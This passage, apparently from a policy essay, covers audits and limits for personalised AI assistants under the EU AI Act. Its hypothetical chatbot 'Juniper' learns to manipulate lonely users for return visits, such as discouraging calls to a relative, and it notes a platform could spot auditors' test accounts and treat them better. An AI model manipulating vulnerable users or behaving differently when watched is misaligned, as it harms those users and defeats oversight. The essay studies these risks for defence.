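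An aggregate reward has much the same drawback but gives stronger protection. It suits advertising like AdLlama's, where thousands of people see the same text. In a chatbot almost every reply is different, so the operator would have to average over broad types of reply, such as all those that encourage contact with a relative, and would lose most of the detail. The average must also include all kinds of users, because an average over lonely users alone would teach Juniper what works on them.

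With either method, a model can still exploit weaknesses that most people share, as El and Zou's models did, and a separate delivery system can still choose who sees which message. But a random sample of messages is more likely to reveal any harm.

### Limiting and showing the profile

An operator could delete a user's history after, say, 30 days, so that the assistant could no longer combine a bereavement in March with money trouble in June. In a 2024 ruling against Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that a platform may not use all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type. But Williams and colleagues found that even a short history can be enough for targeting. Deleting records also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them.

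Deleting an assistant's stored personal data would force users to repeat themselves, and could be dangerous if the data included an allergy. Deletion can also destroy evidence, because a habit that develops over months is visible only in months of records. The operator could delete the data from the assistant's memory while auditors keep a small, restricted sample, but this would give up some of the privacy that deletion was meant to provide.

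Showing people their profiles is easier. A user can correct a wrong guess or remove a note such as "divorced last year", and a journalist can find out what kinds of facts the system collects. If the profile consists of 81 numbers or a pattern inside the model, the operator would first have to translate it into words. Even a readable profile does not show how the system uses the information, which matters most here. A user who reads "often alone in the evenings" learns what Juniper has recorded about her, but not that it uses this to discourage her from phoning her sister. She might even take the note as a sign that the assistant is attentive.

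### Keeping records and comparing users

To investigate a complaint, an operator needs to know which message went to whom, which version of the model wrote it, what profile the model had read and which other candidates the system rejected. The rejected candidates are essential when the system uses best-of-k selection. If Juniper gave each of its two million users ten replies a day, each chosen from 12 candidates of two kilobytes, it would have to store about 480 gigabytes a day, which a company of this size can afford.

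The larger drawback of keeping logs is that they create another store of intimate conversations that someone could steal or misuse. Keeping only a random sample reduces this risk. If each user has one conversation a day, a 1% sample contains 20,000 conversations a day, of which about 400 come from lonely users and 200 contain the harmful habit. That is plenty for an investigator who thinks of looking at lonely users, but the habit could go unnoticed if nobody does.

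An operator can check whether its model treats some users differently by comparing messages across accounts. Before each release, it can run paired-profile tests on a fixed list of traits, and after release it can compare groups of real users in the logs. The worked audit's test of 40 traits would add less than 0.1% to the number of conversations Juniper handles in a day. The test would detect a model that treats lonely or dependent users differently, but not one that responds to a trait missing from the list or manipulates everyone equally.

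Outsiders can make the same comparison only with test accounts, which many platforms forbid. A platform could easily permit them for registered auditors, but it would then know which accounts to treat well. Some tests should therefore use accounts the platform cannot identify.

These records also have legal value because the Commission asks what a company did to prevent foreseeable harm. An operator with regular comparisons and a record of the problems it fixed is in a better position than one that can only say it had good intentions. The same records could count against an operator that found a problem and ignored it, which may tempt some companies not to look for problems.

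### Protecting useful personalisation

A rule that removed all personal data would remove much that people value, though it would be simpler than any of these measures. The Commission's examples of acceptable systems include personalised teaching for people with impaired sight or hearing and assistants that help older people with their health. It even accepts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is large.

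Learning from individual responses can be useful too. In the vaccination campaigns that Shchetkina and Berman analysed, using an aggregate reward would have lost the gains from matching messages to people. Those who lose most when everyone gets the single best message are often people who differ from the majority, including people with disabilities or little money, whom point (b) of the AI Act is meant to protect.

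These campaigns differ from Juniper mainly in the reward. A vaccination is good for nearly everyone who agrees to it, so learning what persuades each person mostly serves that person. A return visit benefits the operator but may be good or bad for the user. It therefore makes sense to restrict individual rewards most when they measure clicks, time or return visits, and to allow more when they measure something users would still endorse months later. Even then, the operator has to check how the system gets its results, because a false story about a sick child could also raise vaccination rates.
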